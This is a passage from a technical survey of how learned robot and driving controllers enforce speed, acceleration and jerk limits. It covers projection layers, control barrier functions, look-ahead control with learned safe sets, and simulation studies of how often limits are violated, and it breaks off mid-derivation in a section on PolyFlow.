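where $A^+ = A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}$. This moves each violated constraint exactly to its boundary and leaves the values of the others unchanged. The result is not always the nearest permitted point. If $A$ is the identity matrix, the formula is ordinary clipping. Min and Azizan prove that the output satisfies every constraint, provided that some output can satisfy them all and that the rows of $A$ are linearly independent. The second condition rules out having more rows than outputs.

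A common robot arm already breaks that condition. If a policy outputs the six components of the hand's linear and angular velocity, each of the seven joint speeds is a linear function of those six numbers in any given pose. Seven limits on six outputs can't be independent. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, show that HardNet can return a point outside the permitted set when constraints depend on each other. Their own layer drops the condition. It takes each small group $\gamma$ of constraints in turn and computes a candidate that lies exactly on their boundaries:

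$$P_\gamma = y - A_\gamma^{+}\big(A_\gamma y - b_\gamma\big) + \big(I - A_\gamma^{+}A_\gamma\big)w.$$

The last term moves the candidate along the boundary by an amount $w$ that a second network learns. The layer discards candidates that violate any other constraint and returns the remaining one nearest to $y$. Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one candidate remains whenever all the constraints can be satisfied at once.

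The number of groups grows quickly with the number of constraints. Upper and lower limits on seven joints make 14 constraints, which form 6,475 groups of up to six, or 3,017 in CAffNet-Lite, Zhao and colleagues' reduced version. On 1,000 small optimisation problems with five outputs, their full layer took 1.3 seconds and HardNet took less than 2 milliseconds. However, HardNet violated nearly all the equality constraints on those problems, which had more constraints than its proof covers.

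For the arm, uniform scaling like that in the Piper arm's software takes much less computation. Standing still satisfies every joint speed limit, so shrinking the whole hand velocity far enough brings every joint within its limit. Scaling fails when the arm must not stand still, for instance because it has to move out of someone's way.

A limit on total speed is not linear, since its boundary is round. Eight linear constraints can approximate the disc by an octagon, which costs up to 8% of the permitted speed if it lies inside the disc and allows up to 8% too much if it lies outside. For the exact disc together with joint limits, Min and Azizan describe a layer that solves a small optimisation problem each time:

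$$P(y) = \arg\min_{z}\ \|z-y\| \quad\text{subject to } z\in C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of permitted outputs in situation $x$. Standard solvers handle this reliably if $C(x)$ is convex, and training signals can pass through them. Some diffusion and flow planners apply such corrections while they generate a plan, and PolyFlow builds the constraint into the flow itself.

### Adding the layer during or after training

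The layer gives the same guarantee on its output whether engineers include it during training or add it later, but the choice affects how well the policy does its task. Suppose a policy commands a hand to move at 0.6 metres per second for half a second and then closes the gripper. If a clip added after training limits the hand to 0.5 metres per second, the gripper closes 5 centimetres short of the object. A policy trained with the clip could have learned to close the gripper later.

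Liao and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning by comparing two versions, both with a clip. The critic, a second network that estimates how much reward an action will lead to, took the clip into account in one version and evaluated the action before clipping in the other. The version whose critic took the clip into account earned more reward in all eight comparisons on tight limits, but the gap varied widely. With one training algorithm, its average return was 3,796 against 1,798 on the half-cheetah and 5,204 against 5,191 on the humanoid.

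Min and Azizan compared a network trained with their layer against a conventional controller with an added safety filter. Both steered a simulated vehicle around two obstacles without a violation. On a combined measure of distance from the goal and control effort, where lower is better, the trained network scored 519 and the filtered controller 948. This is weaker evidence about whether to add the layer during or after training, because the filtered controller was not trained and its designers had ignored the obstacles. Zhao and colleagues made a closer comparison by adding the same kind of layer to an unconstrained network after training. The robot then got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal.

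Both HardNet and CAffNet come with a proof that the layer doesn't restrict what a large enough network can learn, apart from excluding functions that break the constraints. The proofs don't cover how easily training finds a good function.

### Why a correction at the sign comes too late

Suppose a car travels at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) towards a sign where the limit falls to 20 mph (8.9 metres per second). A clip on the speed command permits 40 until the sign and 20 from there on, so the commanded speed never breaks the limit. The car can't change its speed at once, however. A constant deceleration $a$ over a distance $d$ reduces the square of the speed by $2ad$, so slowing from $v$ to $v_2$ takes

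$$d = \frac{v^2 - v_2^2}{2a} = \frac{17.9^2-8.9^2}{2\times 2} \approx 60\ \text{m}$$

at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared. The car exceeds the limit for 60 metres and four and a half seconds, although every command was legal.

To comply, the car has to satisfy a condition before it reaches the sign. At distance $d$ from it, the speed is safe if

$$v^2 \le v_2^2 + 2ad.$$

This allows 40 mph at 60 metres from the sign, 35 mph at 40 metres and 28 mph at 20 metres. If the brakes respond half a second late, the car travels another 9 metres before it starts to slow, so it needs 69 metres in all. A car that first detects the sign at 50 metres can't comply at this deceleration unless it already has the limit from a map.

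In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) give the condition for a vehicle to meet a speed limit ahead as $B(v) \le d + B(V)$, where $B$ is the distance needed to stop from a given speed, $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $V$ is the limit ahead and $d$ is the distance to where it begins. In their example, the limit drops from 100 km/h to 50 km/h after 40 metres, and the car brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared. At 90 km/h, the car is within the current limit but cannot slow to 50 km/h in time. At 60 km/h it can, but not if it first accelerates at full power for one second. Bozga and Sifakis therefore check the state each action leads to as well as the present speed.

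The same condition with $v_2 = 0$ applies to a robot joint near the end of its range, where $d$ is the remaining angle and $a$ is the maximum angular deceleration. The joint's effective speed cap falls to zero as it approaches that end.

### Control barrier functions

The braking condition can become a rule for each moment. Let

$$h = v_2^2 + 2ad - v^2,$$

so that the car is safe when $h \ge 0$. The distance to the sign shrinks at the rate $v$, and the speed changes at the rate $u$, the car's acceleration. Hence

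$$\dot h = -2av - 2vu = -2v(a+u).$$

A control barrier function is a function $h$ for which some available action always keeps $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) proves that a system that starts in the safe set, where $h\ge0$, and obeys this inequality never leaves the set. For example, if $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$, then $h$ can shrink no faster than $e^{-\gamma t}$, so it never drops below zero.

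For the car, the rule limits the acceleration to

$$u \le -a + \frac{\gamma h}{2v}.$$

When $h$ is large, the limit is too high to constrain the policy. At $h=0$ it requires the full braking of 2 metres per second squared. For a policy that would otherwise hold 40 mph, the rule first takes effect $v/\gamma$ metres before the last possible braking point. With $\gamma$ at 1 per second, braking starts gently about 78 metres from the sign. A larger $\gamma$ delays the braking and makes it more abrupt.

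A safety filter of this kind computes the smallest change to the policy's action that satisfies the rule:

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to } \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The rule is linear in $u$ for most machines, so enforcing it means projecting onto linear constraints, which a computer can do quickly. For a single acceleration command, the projection is a clip whose bound depends on the state. Min and Azizan's vehicle used the same rule as the constraint in its output layer.

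A fixed speed cap is the easiest limit to enforce. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) uses $h = v_{\max} - v$, which, ignoring friction, limits the acceleration to $v_{\max}-v$. A car 2 metres per second below its cap may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and one at the cap may not accelerate. If a gust pushes the car above the cap, the rule requires braking in proportion to the excess, so the excess shrinks towards zero. A distance limit is harder to enforce because acceleration affects distance only through speed. The designer must either include speed in $h$, as the braking condition does, or apply the rule twice in succession.

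Designers can easily overlook that the definition requires an *available* action. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) gives the example of a car that must keep a minimum distance from the one in front. A barrier function built only from that distance classifies some states as safe even though the car would come too close under full braking. Adding the distance covered under full braking removes those states. In 2016, Ames and colleagues called the general problem an open question when inputs are limited and affect the constraints only indirectly.

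Much of this literature concerns adaptive cruise control, where the guarantee covers distance to the car in front and speed is often only a target. For example, *Auxiliary-Variable Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Systems* (2023) treats the desired speed as a relaxed constraint, and the safe distance and acceleration limits as hard constraints. A car under such a controller can therefore exceed the desired speed without violating any guarantee.

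### Look-ahead control and learned safe sets

Barrier functions need a formula for the safe states, and nobody has a simple one for a robot arm with several joints and nearby obstacles. Model predictive control, or look-ahead control, searches for a safe plan instead. At each step, the controller uses a model of the machine to plan a short way ahead under all the constraints, carries out the first action and plans again.

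With a short planning horizon, the car can again account for the sign too late to slow down in time. A car that plans 2 seconds ahead at 40 mph looks only 36 metres down the road, but it needs 60 metres to brake. The usual remedy is to require the last planned state to lie in a control-invariant set, which means that from every state in the set, some permitted action leads to another state in the set. For the car, the states that satisfy the braking condition form such a set. If the model is exact, a controller that finds one plan ending in the set can always find another.

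For nearly any machine, the states at rest form a control-invariant set, but plans that must end at rest are slow. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) tested this requirement on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target near obstacles. The arm never failed when every plan had to end at rest, but its objective value, where lower is better, was more than 30% above the best possible. It hit an obstacle or a joint limit in almost 70% of 400 runs when plans had no end condition and a horizon of 15 steps.

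To get a larger set, Lunardi and colleagues trained a neural network on the answers to many stopping problems. Each problem fixes the arm's pose and its direction of movement, and asks for the highest speed from which the arm can still stop within 45 steps without a collision or a broken limit. The network $\phi$ learns to predict that speed, and the safe set consists of the states with

$$\|\dot q\| \le (1-\alpha)\,\phi(x),$$

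where $\|\dot q\|$ is the combined joint speed and $\alpha$ is a safety margin. This is a speed cap that the arm's situation determines. With a margin of 30% and a predicted maximum of 2 radians per second, the controller allows 1.4. The data took 10 hours to generate for four moving joints and 72 hours for five, which limits how far the method can scale.

A learned set is only approximately invariant. Lunardi and colleagues sampled 100,000 states near the boundary of each of two learned sets. For 0.91% of the states in one set and 0.72% in the other, they found no action that kept the arm inside. So they also developed controllers that need a weaker property, roughly that the arm can return to the set after leaving it for a few steps. Only 0.02% and 0.07% of the sampled states failed the weakest version they defined. With margins above 30%, one of these controllers failed in under 2% of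 runs, and the objective it minimizes was about 18% above the best possible value.

If the controller finds no acceptable new plan, it stops the arm as a last resort. It follows the previous plan to a state in the safe set, then follows a separately computed trajectory to rest. The safe set does not have to be invariant, but the arm must be able to stop from every state in it. The margin makes this more likely but does not guarantee it.

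### Model error, tracking and safety margins

Every result on barrier functions and look-ahead control so far assumes an accurate model of the machine. The braking example assumes a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. If that is the most the brakes can deliver on level ground, a 5% descent reduces it by about 0.5 and increases the stopping distance from 60 metres to 79. *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (2026) states the general requirement that guaranteed braking must exceed the combined pull of the steepest slope and the worst disturbance; otherwise, no finite stopping distance is certain.

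*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) measures the effect of such errors in a simulated cruise control. The car came further inside its safe distance as the error in the assumed road gradient grew. A stricter barrier rule reduced the violation but made the car brake harder. When Lunardi and colleagues randomly changed the masses and inertias of the simulated arm, their controllers failed more often as the error grew, and less often with wider margins around obstacles and joint limits.

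A safety margin can extend a guarantee about the commanded speed to the executed speed. If the motor controller keeps the executed speed within 0.08 metres per second of the command, capping the command at 0.92 prevents the executed speed from exceeding 1.0. This guarantee depends on the 0.08 figure, which usually comes from tests and may not hold for a heavier load. The margin also reduces the maximum speed by 8%, even when tracking is perfect.

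Digital controllers introduce a further error because they hold each command for a whole time step, while the barrier rule assumes continuous adjustment. With the fixed cap, the speed after a step of length $\Delta t$ is at most $v + \gamma(v_{\max}-v)\Delta t$, which stays within the cap only if $\gamma\,\Delta t \le 1$. At ten commands per second, $\gamma$ can be at most 10.

### Conflicting constraints and slack variables

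A filter can't satisfy constraints that contradict each other. Suppose an arm must keep its hand below 0.25 metres per second, but an approaching cart will hit it unless it moves away at 0.4 or more. No velocity meets both requirements, so a solver that treats both as hard constraints returns no answer. Engineers often avoid this by adding a slack variable $s \ge 0$, which lets the controller violate one of the constraints by $s$ in exchange for a penalty. If the slack is on the speed cap, the cap becomes a soft constraint, and the hand moves at 0.4 with $s = 0.15$.

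The form of the penalty determines whether the controller also exceeds the cap when it has no need to. Suppose a policy asks for a speed of 1.2 under a cap of 1, and the filter minimises $(v-1.2)^2 + ws$ with $v \le 1+s$. At the cap, going slightly faster reduces the first term at a rate of 0.4, so any weight $w$ above 0.4 holds the speed at exactly 1. A penalty of $ws^2$ behaves differently, because it costs almost nothing near the cap. The result is then

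$$v = \frac{1.2+w}{1+w},$$

which is 1.018 for a weight of 10 and stays above 1 for every finite weight. A controller with this penalty would exceed the cap on every step on which the policy asks for too much, by a small amount.

Ames and colleagues add slack to the performance goal but keep safety as a hard constraint. In one controller, Lunardi and colleagues use a linear penalty on the end condition. They note that the condition holds exactly, whenever that is possible, only if the penalty's weight exceeds a threshold. That threshold depends on the problem, just as the 0.4 above depends on the size of the policy's commands.

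### Computing time

A correction must also be ready before the machine needs it. Clipping and radial scaling take a negligible, fixed time, but solvers can take longer on hard problems. In Lunardi and colleagues' simulations, one controller finished 99% of its calculations within 4.8 milliseconds, just under the 5-millisecond time step. On the physical arm, the time step was 10 milliseconds, and the whole cycle took longer than that about 8% of the time.

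To be this fast, the controllers perform only one round of improvement per step instead of solving the problem fully, so the resulting plan may violate a constraint. The software then checks the joint and obstacle limits and falls back on the previous plan if the new one violates them. It doesn't apply the same check to the learned safe set, because requiring plans to stay strictly inside it caused many needless stops. The recorded plans sometimes lay slightly outside that set. The theorem covers a controller that solves each problem exactly, not the faster approximation that runs on the robot.

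## Simulation experiments comparing architectures, action formats and training data

How often a learned controller violates a limit depends on its network, what its outputs represent, its training data and its training objective. To separate their effects, an experiment must change only one of these at a time and keep the task and the limits fixed. Few experiments do this for speed alone, and the best-controlled ones mostly count violations of limits on steering, acceleration or position.

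### Three traffic predictors with the same training

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Dynamics Enforcer*, trained three networks to forecast the motion of cars, trucks and buses that a drone had filmed at intersections. They used a recurrent network, which updates a memory as it reads past states in order; a state-space model, a newer design that also keeps a running memory; and a transformer. Each network takes in two seconds of positions, headings and speeds, and forecasts the next three seconds in 15 steps. All three were trained only to minimise mean squared error, with no penalty for impossible movements. The networks do not control vehicles, so their violation rates describe the motion they generate.

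Yu and colleagues set the limits by hand, using values they considered reasonable. Speed must be between 0 and 22 metres per second (79 km/h), the steering angle within 0.5 radians (29 degrees) of straight ahead, and acceleration between −8 and 4 metres per second squared. Heading is also limited to a permitted range. The table shows the share of steps on which the forecasts broke a limit, averaged over five training runs per network.

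| Network | Speed or heading | Steering | Any limit | Any limit, after clipping | Average position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 1.08% | 4.83% | 5.72% | 4.68% | 0.63 |
| State-space | 1.10% | 5.04% | 5.83% | 4.78% | 0.63 |
| Transformer | 0.72% | 3.07% | 3.58% | 2.88% | 0.70 |

The recorded traffic used for training broke a limit on 0.47% of steps under the same scoring, so the networks broke limits roughly 8 to 12 times as often. No forecast broke the acceleration limits.

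Speeds above 22 metres per second account for at most a fifth of the violating steps, because the published figure also includes heading violations and speeds below zero. Negative speeds may be the more common fault. The table covers only vehicles that moved more than half a metre during the forecast, and including the rest raises the average violation rate from 5.0% to 13.8%. Steering is unlikely to explain that increase, since the scoring sets the steering angle to zero below half a metre per second. Forecasts that parked cars will creep backwards are a more likely cause.

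The transformer broke limits least often, although its position forecasts were the least accurate by 11% to 13%. The gap in violation rates, about two percentage points, is larger than the typical standard deviation between training runs (0.6 to 1.0 points), but single runs ranged from 2.3% to 6.9%. Yu and colleagues did not test what caused the gap. The transformer also has a different decoder, which computes each future step from a separate learned query, while the other two networks produce all 15 steps at once.

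### Why clipping left the steering violations

The networks forecast no steering angle. The scoring works it out from successive states with a simple model of a car:

$$\delta = \arctan\frac{L\,\Delta\theta}{\bar v\,\Delta t},$$

where $L$ is the distance between the axles (2.7 metres), $\Delta\theta$ the change in heading during the step, $\bar v$ the average speed and $\Delta t$ the step length of 0.2 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the heading can change by 23 degrees in a step before the steering angle reaches its limit. At 2 metres per second it can change by only 4.6 degrees, so a small heading error in a slow turn is enough for a violation.

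Clipping the states removed every speed and heading violation but left nearly all the steering violations, because each speed and heading can be within its own range even when the change between two headings is impossible for a car.

Clipping also left every forecast position unchanged. These networks output speed and position separately, so lowering the speed output may not remedy speeding. If the speed output is 24 metres per second and the successive positions also imply 24, clipping lowers the speed output to 22, but the positions still imply 24.

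The Markovian Dynamics Enforcer (MaDE) corrects states and steering together. For each forecast step, it infers the acceleration and steering angle that would produce the movement, then recomputes the next state from these controls using a simple car model and a learned correction. If the result breaks a limit, MaDE adjusts the controls by gradient descent for up to 50 rounds, recomputing the state after each.

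MaDE cut the average violation rate from 5.0% to about 1%. Nearly all of this improvement came from steering, where violations almost disappeared, partly because MaDE clips the controls to their permitted range at every adjustment and the scoring uses those controls instead of recovering them from MaDE's states.

The rate of speed and heading violations did not improve. It averaged about 0.97% both before and after the correction, although the size of the violations roughly halved. The published settings may explain this. Suppose a forecast speed is 1 metre per second too high. Changing the acceleration by one unit changes the speed by 0.2 over a step, so with a gradient step size of 0.01, each round removes

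$$0.01 \times 2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.0008$$

of the excess. After 50 rounds, 96% of it remains. This assumes that the software measures speed and acceleration in metres and seconds and adds no momentum to the updates. It fits another of Yu and colleagues' figures: MaDE ran out of rounds with a violation left on 0.96% of steps, almost exactly the final violation rate.

The correction made the forecasts less accurate. Average position error rose by a factor of 1.57 to 1.83, and the error at three seconds rose from about 1.7 metres to 3.0. MaDE computes each state from the last corrected one, so deviations can build up. The corrected forecasts also fit the simple car model more closely than recordings of real vehicles do, and Yu and colleagues don't claim the corrected forecasts are more physically realistic.

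Consistency with a car model also does not prevent violations. When Yu and colleagues ran a standard smoothing method with the same car model but without the limits, the violation rate rose to between 6.5% and 8.6%. Without the final adjustment, MaDE's recomputed states broke a limit on 11.8% of steps.

### Commands for acceleration, steering and jerk

In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) varied what a driving policy commands while keeping its network, training algorithm and training budget fixed. They trained each version with PPO on 80,000 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested it on 10,000 others. The study's limits are for passenger comfort and apply to acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), both along the road and sideways. The researchers measured how the simulated car actually moved, not the policy's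 commands.

The limit on sideways acceleration indirectly caps speed in a bend, though none of these limits is itself a speed cap. A car at speed $v$ on a curve of radius $r$ has a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r$. With a limit of 4 metres per second squared, for example, a car can take a curve of 25-metre radius at up to 10 metres per second.

In the basic format, called Classic, the policy picks one of 7 accelerations and one of 13 steering rates every tenth of a second. The format doesn't limit how much these can change between steps, so the policy can switch from braking at 4 metres per second squared to accelerating at 4 in a single step, a jerk of 80 metres per second cubed. The trained policies exceeded the limits for aggressive human driving on far more than a quarter of their steps, mostly in sideways jerk, and the worst jerk was about 46 times the limit.

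Commanding the steering angle instead of its rate led to more violations but barely changed the share of cars that reached their goal. In a third format, the policy commanded jerk, and the simulator integrated the jerk to get an acceleration, which it kept within range. This removed the acceleration violations but increased the jerk violations, because some of the jerk commands the policy could choose were above the jerk limit.

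At every step, Rothenhäusler and colleagues calculated which steering and acceleration commands would keep the next acceleration and jerk within the limits. They calculated the two jointly because sideways acceleration depends on both. They compared two ways of restricting the policy to those commands. One clips each command to the permitted range. The other spreads the same 7 accelerations and 13 steering rates evenly across that range at every step, with the middle choice repeating the previous command where possible.

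The permitted steering angle shrinks roughly with the square of speed. With the same example limit and 2.7 metres between the axles, a car can steer by 23 degrees at 5 metres per second but by only about 1.5 degrees at 20. At high speed, clipping therefore reduces most of the fixed steering commands to the largest permitted angle, and the policy can no longer make fine corrections.

| Action format | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
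|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, no limits | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Jerk, no limits | 97.68% | 1.16% | 0.53% |
| Jerk, fixed safe choices | 96.39% | 1.79% | 1.00% |
| Classic, clipped | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Classic, rescaled choices | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |

The last three rows show results with the limits for aggressive driving enforced. Both restricted Classic formats brought violations close to zero. The rare remaining violations occurred when, for example, the steering was already at its mechanical stop, and the worst was 0.26% above the jerk limit. Rescaling reached the goal only 0.12 percentage points more often than clipping. Under the tighter limits for normal driving, rescaling reached the goal in 92.73% of cases and clipping in 92.51%, but clipping led to slightly fewer collisions.

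With the limits, goal completion fell by under two points, but the collision rate more than tripled, which is a large increase to accept for comfort. Rothenhäusler and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the limits do little harm, citing the small drop in goal completion. They argue that the unrestricted policies' low collision rate is misleading because it depends on last-second manoeuvres that no passenger would accept. That is a fair objection to using those policies as a benchmark, although a real car may be physically able to perform some of the manoeuvres.

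A policy that plans smooth motion can still command abrupt changes. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) built a flow-matching planner that outputs 3.2 seconds of accelerations and curvatures. The planner runs twenty times a second, and the car carries out only the first command of each plan. The average jerk was 0.07 metres per second cubed within a plan. Between the first commands of successive plans it was 1.32, about 19 times as much, so a count based on the plans alone would have missed most of the abrupt changes.

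### The number and quality of demonstrations

In *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?*, Foland, Cohn and colleagues (2025) tested how training data affects how accurately a diffusion policy keeps a constraint. Two simulated arms had to carry a box to a shelf without changing the grippers' relative position. A person recorded 200 demonstrations while software enforced this constraint almost perfectly. The researchers then made three noisier copies of the data, with average position errors of 0.40, 1.01 and 2.02 centimetres, and trained 16 policies on different amounts of each.

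The measure was how far the policy's planned joint angles would move the grippers from their current relative position. It excludes any correction by the motor controllers and any give in the grippers.

| Demonstrations | Error with clean data (cm) | Error with the noisiest data (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.38 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.32 | 1.48 |
| 150 | 1.24 | 1.44 |
| 200 | 1.22 | 1.30 |

Four times as much clean data reduced the error by only 12%. Extra data helped more when it was noisy. With 200 demonstrations, the noise raised the error by less than 7%. Foland and colleagues suggest that with enough examples the policy averages out errors in random directions. Task success depended more on data quality, since 50 clean demonstrations produced more full successes than 200 of the noisiest. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations with physical arms had an average error of 0.81 centimetres and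 completed the task in 73% of trials.

These results apply only partly to speed caps. Keeping the grippers in a fixed relative position is an equality constraint, which any error violates, so the useful measure is the size of the error. A speed cap is an inequality constraint, so the same error matters only if the demonstrations run close to the limit.

The finding about noise also depends on the errors averaging out to zero. If demonstrators regularly drive an arm too fast, more demonstrations teach the policy to reproduce that speed more accurately. The position errors don't show how large the speed errors were. Foland and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of imitation policy would behave the same way.

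### Results on the DSRL velocity tasks

The DSRL benchmark (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) comes closer to counting speed violations. It supplies recorded runs on many simulated tasks, including Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks, in which each step above a threshold speed counts as one violation. Methods must learn from these recordings, which contain both safe and unsafe behaviour, without trying actions of their own (offline learning).

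*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods with a budget of 10 steps above the threshold per episode. The benchmark's original protocol uses budgets of 20, 40 and 80 on these tasks, and results under different budgets are not comparable because some methods use the budget as a target. The table converts the paper's results into the average number of steps above the threshold per episode, out of a normal maximum of 1,000.

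| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning of all recorded runs | 122 | 179 | 30 |
| BCQ-Lag (penalty on cost) | 185 | 571 | 41 |
| CDT (transformer) | 9.1 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| TREBI (diffusion) | 0 | 2.3 | 13.1 |
| FISOR (diffusion) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cloned network exceeded the threshold on 3% to 18% of steps, while the transformer and diffusion policies did so on at most 1.5%. The table compares training objectives as much as networks, because every method below the first row uses information about cost. The cloned network learned to copy every run, including the unsafe ones, so its training did not discourage high speeds. CDT, the Constrained Decision Transformer, takes a desired reward and a cost limit as inputs, and TREBI steers its plans with a separate estimate of their cost. BCQ-Lag, which uses neither a transformer nor a diffusion model, also uses cost information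 but did worse than cloning.

FISOR, Zheng and colleagues' own method, first estimates the worst violation that would still occur from a state $s$ under the best possible policy $\pi$:

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi \max_t h(s_t),$$

where $h$ is positive when a state breaks the limit. If $V_h^*(s)$ is zero or less, some policy can stay safe from there on. In such states, FISOR learns from the recorded actions that it predicts to be safe and gives more weight to those with high reward. In all other states it favours the actions that reduce future violations. When running, it draws 16 actions from its diffusion policy and takes the one it estimates to be safest.

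FISOR's reward also matters when interpreting its zeros. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the reward of the worst recorded run and 1 is that of the best. FISOR scored 0.89 for the ant and the half-cheetah but −0.04 for the swimmer, which stayed below the threshold by making less progress than in any recorded run.

Later work with the same budget shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a diffusion planner called SDGD, which stayed within the budget on all five velocity tasks. Its swimmer exceeded the threshold on 1.5 steps per episode and earned a reward of 0.47. Its two-legged walker exceeded the threshold on 9.8 of the 10 permitted steps and earned only 0.09. On the same walker task, CAPS, which switches between several policies and doesn't use diffusion, exceeded the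 threshold on 0.1 steps and earned 0.80.

Results for the same method also differ widely between papers. The ant controlled by CDT exceeded the threshold on 9.1 steps in Zheng and colleagues' tests and on 30.8 in Chen and colleagues', so it met the budget only in the first. With the one-legged hopper, CAPS averaged 0.1 steps over the threshold in Chen and colleagues' tests but 16.1 in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with a standard deviation of 15.3. Small differences between methods on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

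The pass mark is also an average, so single episodes can go well over the budget. Newer papers still use this test, even when their training does not depend on an average budget. Examples are *EpiFlow* (2026), which uses flow matching, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which trains with an estimate of whether each state is safe.

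### Separating the network from its training

Zheng and colleagues kept FISOR's objective but replaced its diffusion policy with a Gaussian one on six tasks in which a simulated car must avoid hazards. Costs rose on all six, to between 2.8 and 8.5 times their previous level, and five of the Gaussian policies exceeded the budget, which all the diffusion policies had met. Keeping the diffusion policy but removing the part of the objective that teaches it to recover from unsafe states raised costs more than the network change did on four of the six tasks.

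The Gaussian result is good evidence that the network matters for avoiding hazards, but it may not apply to speed. A car can often pass a hazard on either side, and a Gaussian centred between the two safe routes is centred on the hazard. A speed cap permits every speed up to the limit, so any speed between two permitted speeds is also permitted. Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the test on the velocity tasks.

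Chen and colleagues varied the training method on a velocity task while keeping a diffusion planner. SDGD learns to generate plans for a given violation budget and uses a separate reward estimate to improve them. With this method, the hopper exceeded the speed threshold on 3.4 steps per episode, which was within the budget. When they swapped the two roles, using a separate estimate to keep violations down, it did so on 19.2 steps, which was over the budget.

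Ceresini and colleagues' flow-matching planner also allows a comparison of averaging and generation within one trained network. The planner always starts from zero instead of random noise, and a single step from there ideally gives the same average as a regression policy. With ten steps instead of one, collisions fell from 9.25% to 3.75% of episodes in familiar types of scene, and the jerk between successive commands fell from 2.13 to 1.32 metres per second cubed.

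This test is slightly unfair to regression. The single step starts from zero, but the planner outputs 128 numbers, and random noise in that many dimensions is almost never close to zero, so the network was rarely trained on inputs near that point. A network trained only to predict the average might do better. Ceresini and colleagues do not report the number of speed violations, although the planner's input includes the speed limit.

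No study here isolates the effect of network architecture on speeding. Yu and colleagues come closest because their three predictors share the same data, loss and limits. Their rates of speed and heading violations ranged from 0.72% for the transformer to 1.10% for the state-space model, but each rate is based on five training runs, and most of the violations may be negative speeds. All three predictors are also regression models, so the comparison doesn't show whether a diffusion or flow-matching policy would exceed a speed cap more often.

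## Simulation experiments on enforcing limits in diffusion and flow planners

Diffusion and flow-matching planners turn noise into a plan over several passes, so designers can correct the plan during those passes or after them. Few experiments on such corrections limit speed alone. Most limit position or torque, or combine a speed limit with other limits.

### Where a correction can enter

Let $x$ be an unfinished plan, a list of waypoints that still contains noise. The mildest correction is guidance, which nudges the plan after each pass in the direction that reduces a penalty $J$:

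$$x \leftarrow x - w\,\nabla J(x).$$

For a speed cap, $J$ could be the sum of the squared excess speeds. Guidance doesn't guarantee that a plan will stay within the limit, and the weight $w$ is hard to set. In *Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints*, Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig (2024) found that guided plans for a robot arm often either stayed partly inside a forbidden area or ended up needlessly far from it.

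Projection at every pass replaces $x$ with the nearest permitted plan $P(x)$, which the network receives as input for the next pass. SafeFlow and SafeDiffuser, the baselines in several of these experiments, instead apply control barrier functions, treating the unfinished plan as the machine's state and sampling progress as time. With these functions, the plan may break the limits early on but should satisfy them by the last pass.

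A designer can also leave the noise alone and correct the finished plan that the network currently expects. In a diffusion model, the unfinished plan is a mixture $x = \alpha x_0 + \sigma\varepsilon$ of a clean plan $x_0$ and noise $\varepsilon$. The network's noise estimate $\hat\varepsilon$ therefore gives a prediction of the clean plan:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x-\sigma\hat\varepsilon}{\alpha}.$$

DiRecT, the planner by Giaretta and colleagues, projects the predicted clean plan $\hat x_0$ and shifts the unfinished plan by $\alpha\,(P(\hat x_0)-\hat x_0)$. If two predicted waypoints are 0.08 apart and the cap allows 0.05, projection moves each 0.015 towards the other. With $\alpha=0.8$, the corresponding noisy waypoints each move by 0.012 and keep all their noise. Giaretta and colleagues describe the derivation as similar in spirit to HardFlow, a method for flow-matching models.

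The simplest option is to let sampling finish and then project the result onto the permitted set once. PolyFlow needs no projection because none of its updates can leave that set. However, it requires a specially trained network, while guidance and projection work with an existing one.

### How PolyFlow stays inside the limits

PolyFlow handles limits that form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region defined by inequalities $a_i^\top x \le b_i$. Speed limits on single joints fit this form even when the plan consists of waypoints, because $q_{k+1}-q_k \le c\,\Delta t$ is linear in the waypoints. PolyFlow would need a flat-sided approximation, such as an octagon, to cap total speed.

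Sampling starts at a random point in the largest ball that fits inside the polytope. At each of ten steps, the network outputs a direction $d$ and a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The software then follows the direction until it meets the first wall, an operation called ray shooting. Only walls that the ray approaches matter, which are those with $a_i^\top d > 0$, and the distance to the nearest is

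$$\lambda^* = \min_{i:\,a_i^\top d>0}\ \frac{b_i-a_i^\top x}{a_i^\top d}.$$

The ray meets the wall at $z^* = x+\lambda^* d$, and the plan moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way there:

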